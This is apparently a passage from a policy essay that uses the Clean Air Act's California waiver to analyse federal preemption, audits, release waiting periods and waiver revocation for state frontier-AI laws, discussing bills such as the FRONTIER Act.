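Federal auditors with a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw in each audit would take nine months on average to find it. California's yearly auditors would need an 80 percent chance to find it as quickly. If the federal auditors' chance were above two-thirds, they would find the flaw sooner on average than even perfect yearly audits would. California's determination could depend on two detection rates that nobody has measured.

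For the release rule, it is unclear which approach is safer. A thirty-day delay might give testers time to discover that a model can help design a weapon. But if the model is good at finding software flaws, the delay also keeps it from people who would use it to fix them. California's rule also doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally, while the federal emergency power would.

Adding up the three parts is harder still, because nobody knows how much delay in discovering flaws is worth accepting to get reports 48 hours sooner. California faced a similar problem when it accepted more carbon monoxide in exchange for less nitrogen oxide, but it could measure both pollutants in grams per mile and study the health effects of each. There is no comparable record of injuries from AI catastrophes that could be used to estimate the value of an audit.

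This would not necessarily defeat the waiver, because when nobody can measure the risk, the outcome depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. Under the Clean Air Act's test, California makes the determination, and EPA asks only whether it was arbitrary and capricious. The state could give sensible reasons for preferring independent auditors, and its opponents would struggle to prove those reasons wrong. If the state had to prove that its rules were more protective, as it would under a burden like the one in Frazier's bill, it would probably lose on the same evidence.

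Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by returning to its pre-1977 rule for cars, which required each California standard to be stricter than its federal counterpart. California would then have to require audits at least every six months, and officials could check most of its rules by reading them. The state could no longer offset a weaker rule with a stricter one elsewhere, but those trades are what officials are least able to judge. Officials would still be comparing how strict the rules were, which is easier than comparing their effects on safety.

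The Clean Air Act also treats a car that meets California's standards under a waiver as meeting the federal standards. If the same rule applied to AI audits, a developer could replace its twice-yearly federal audits with California's yearly one. Since the developer serves the same model everywhere, people in Ohio would also lose the more frequent audits, even though their state had not adopted California's rules.

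### Two cars, one model

A carmaker can build one car for California and another for Ohio, but Frazier argues that an AI developer cannot split a training run by state. He contrasts AI training with pig farming under the California law that the Supreme Court let stand in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The law regulates how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, and farmers could in theory keep those pigs separate from the rest.

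Disclosure rules do not have this problem. If California requires more detail than Washington, a developer can publish one longer safety framework for the whole country. It can send the same incident report to both governments, and one audit can serve both if they accept the same auditor. In the invented example they would not, so the developer would have to pay for two audits.

Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, calls the cost of complying with state frontier laws a "rounding error" for the companies they cover. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he also reports no systematic evidence that state AI laws have slowed innovation. That is plausible for laws such as SB 53, which mostly require companies to publish and report information, but it would be less convincing for a waiting period, where the main burden is delay.

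A waiting period does not change the model, so a developer could in principle release it in 49 states and delay it only in California. Frazier assumes that laboratories would comply with California's rules because they have so many users there. The export controls on Fable 5 also suggest that a limited restriction can spread, since they covered only foreign nationals but ended all public access. Location is easier to check than nationality, but many business customers have staff in several states, and people can disguise where they are. Once a developer releases an open-weight model in one state, people in every other state can get copies.

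California's 30-day wait would therefore often apply to the whole country. The car waiver affects other states less, since a buyer in Ohio can still get a car built to the federal standard. But if testers find a dangerous flaw during the wait and the developer fixes it, everyone gets the safer model. There is also no federal fleet average for AI that would let the developer offset the improvement by selling a more dangerous model in Ohio.

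A single national model also weakens one of the best defenses of California's role. States that wanted its cleaner cars had to adopt its standards, which showed that they approved of those standards. With AI, other states would get most of the benefits and delays from California's rules without doing anything, so their inaction would be little evidence of whether they approved.

Frazier's bill addresses this by letting affected people and companies in other states challenge a state AI law in federal court, in their home district if they prefer. If they win, the state pays their legal fees. This gives outsiders some protection, but the most likely plaintiffs are AI companies, and a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a vote. The bill also doesn't help people in other states who want the leading state's rules to be stricter.

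### Two years is too long

Section 177 requires two years' notice, which gives carmakers time to redesign engines and prepare factories. AI companies move much faster. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public about two months after announcing Mythos. A testing rule that took effect after two years might first apply to models that nobody had begun to design when legislators wrote the rule.

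A better lead time would depend on what companies have to do. They can start sending incident reports within weeks, but they may need months to hire auditors, especially if few are licensed. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach: after the law's first year, a company that newly qualifies as a large developer would have 90 days to file a statement of its ownership and contacts. Only a rule that changed training would call for nearly as much notice as carmakers get, and such a rule is the hardest to justify at state level.

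Waivers can also be too short. Under the UNITE-AI Act, a state law would have to expire within 18 months of taking effect, which Frazier chose to match the development cycle of frontier models. All waivers would end when the three-year preemption period ended.

If a state applies six months after the federal law passes and receives a waiver four months later, its rule could run from month 10 to month 28, and a renewal could last only until month 36. A state that applied in month 20 would get a year at most. A year may be long enough to learn whether companies file incident reports and what compliance costs them, but it is far too short to show whether the rule prevents rare catastrophes.

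The bill would also end the state laws themselves when the waivers and federal preemption expired together. Because the bill would then leave no federal rule or right in place, a court could well see ending those laws as the kind of order to the states that *Murphy* forbids.

### Proposals for a federal floor

Several writers want states to have more freedom than a waiver would give them. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, proposes conditional preemption, under which a state law stands if it meets a federal baseline. From the Clean Air Act, he uses section 110 rather than the car waiver as his example. Under that section, states write their own plans for meeting national air quality standards. He also borrows from Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, which the federal and state governments fund together. States can get Medicaid waivers to try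 new arrangements. Under his proposal, NIST would coordinate technical standards, and Congress could use grants or legal protections to encourage states to adopt them.

This approach suits the uses of AI that Hung mostly discusses, such as facial recognition, hiring and predictive policing. An employer in Phoenix can follow different rules from one in Boston. The approach suits frontier models less well. A state's air quality plan deals largely with factories and other sources inside its borders, but many states have no frontier developer to regulate. Washington also has leverage over states in Medicaid because it pays much of the bill, and no comparable federal payment supports state regulation of frontier AI.

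The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also wants a federal floor. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) cites California's car standards as an example of how states can exceed a national baseline and lead others. But the Clean Air Act lets only California write stricter standards for new cars.

The waiver model also fits poorly with one of Alvarez's warnings. She argues that if states needed federal approval for their AI laws, legislators would hesitate to act because a new administration could disagree about what was allowed. She was writing about a possible moratorium, but California's car waivers have the same weakness. A federal floor that states could exceed without approval would address her concern better than the waiver program she praises.

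Weinberg would set a federal floor for existential safety, national security and harms that cross borders, and let states go further. He doubts Congress can keep up alone, since it has never passed a general privacy law. He argues that even an effective Congress would miss ideas that independent state legislatures might find.

A floor works well for disclosure, where extra rules mainly add paperwork, but badly for release conditions. Suppose three states require developers to wait 15, 30 and 60 days after testing. A company that releases its models nationally would have to wait 60 days, so the most cautious state would in effect decide for everyone. A waiver would at least limit that power to a lead state that Congress had chosen. States are also most tempted to impose release conditions for the harms that Weinberg would assign to Congress.

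### The case for a single national rule

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to a summary quoted by Ripon Advance. Many companies also want uniform standards, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Frazier adds that early rules can entrench the largest companies, which can best afford to comply, and that entrenched companies have less reason to pursue disruptive ideas. He also warns that state "experiments" rarely end, because legislatures seldom repeal laws. That concern is sound, and expiry dates are a reasonable answer to it. His point about large companies is weaker for frontier laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to companies with very high revenue or spending.

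In his testimony, Frazier acknowledged that California's emissions rules already affect people in other states. He thought AI was different because flawed state laws could delay access to "the greatest driver of human flourishing we've yet to develop." But if AI can do that much good, a mistake in releasing it could also do a great deal of harm, and no state could correct a single federal rule that was too weak.

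Alvarez's more political reply is that the companies complaining about a patchwork have often been the first to oppose federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules. She also thinks that real conflicts between state laws would soon push Congress to act, as conflicting court decisions on the liability of online platforms did in the 1990s. She may be right about conflicts, but a long waiting period in one state could impose large costs on other states without conflicting with their laws.

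Not everyone on the right wants a single rule, either. The Washington Examiner reported that Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter."

### Protecting a waiver from revocation

A state is unlikely to build an expert AI agency if the state can lose its authority after the next election. The Clean Air Act leaves open who may withdraw a waiver and on what grounds, and an AI statute should specify both.

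Frazier's bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or end a waiver after giving the state notice and a chance to respond or fix the problem. The Secretary could do this if the state has broken the waiver's terms, or if the state's law causes "unforeseen and serious harm to the national interest" that outweighs its local benefits. An administration that simply disliked a law could probably describe its effects that way. A safer statute would allow revocation only if the original decision rested on a factual error, if relevant conditions had changed, or if the state had broken the terms. EPA took a similar view of its own powers in 2022.

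A state about to lose its waiver could get the same hearing that the FRONTIER Act offers AI developers, who would have more protection under that act than California has under the Clean Air Act. A developer under a provisional emergency order would have ten days to request a hearing. The Commerce Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. In the state's case, its law could remain in force until the decision.

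Congress is harder to restrain, because it can always repeal a waiver by passing a law. Drafters can only try to close the faster route it used in 2025, the Congressional Review Act, by stating in the statute that a waiver is an order and that the Act does not apply to it. This would be stronger than EPA's own statements to that effect, which failed to protect California. It would not be a complete defense, because the Senate decides how to apply its own procedures, as it did then.

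Another option is to require the agency to send every waiver to Congress the day it is granted. The period for a fast repeal would then begin immediately, and a later administration could not reopen that period by submitting a seventeen-year-old waiver. Each new waiver could face a simple-majority vote at the start, but the vote would come before companies and other states had come to rely on the waiver. The statute should also say that a repeal does not prevent the agency from granting a similar waiver later.

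The most secure option is for Congress to skip agency approval and write into the law that California may set shorter deadlines for incident reports or require more frequent audits. An administration would then have no waiver to withdraw or send back to Congress, and opponents would have to pass ordinary legislation, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. This would work best for rules that anyone can compare with the federal ones, and less well for release conditions, where an official might need to judge the effect on other states.

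The statute should say what happens if a waiver ends. The 2025 repeals left truck makers caught between Congress and the California board that still had to certify their trucks. A better law would give companies and the states that had copied California a fixed transition period, and would protect companies from federal penalties for having followed California's rules while the waiver was valid.

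AI companies would usually lose less than truck makers if a waiver ended, because a reporting system costs much less than a new engine, but their employees could lose more. Suppose an engineer warns a California agency about a dangerous model, relying on a state whistleblower law, and the waiver for that law ends a week later. The engineer should stay protected, and any reports that companies have already filed should stay confidential.

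Finally, preemption should end if the federal rules do. The ban on state fuel economy laws already works this way, but the ban on state emission standards may not. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. Its Section 9 would preempt state disclosure rules even if the Under Secretary never set the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
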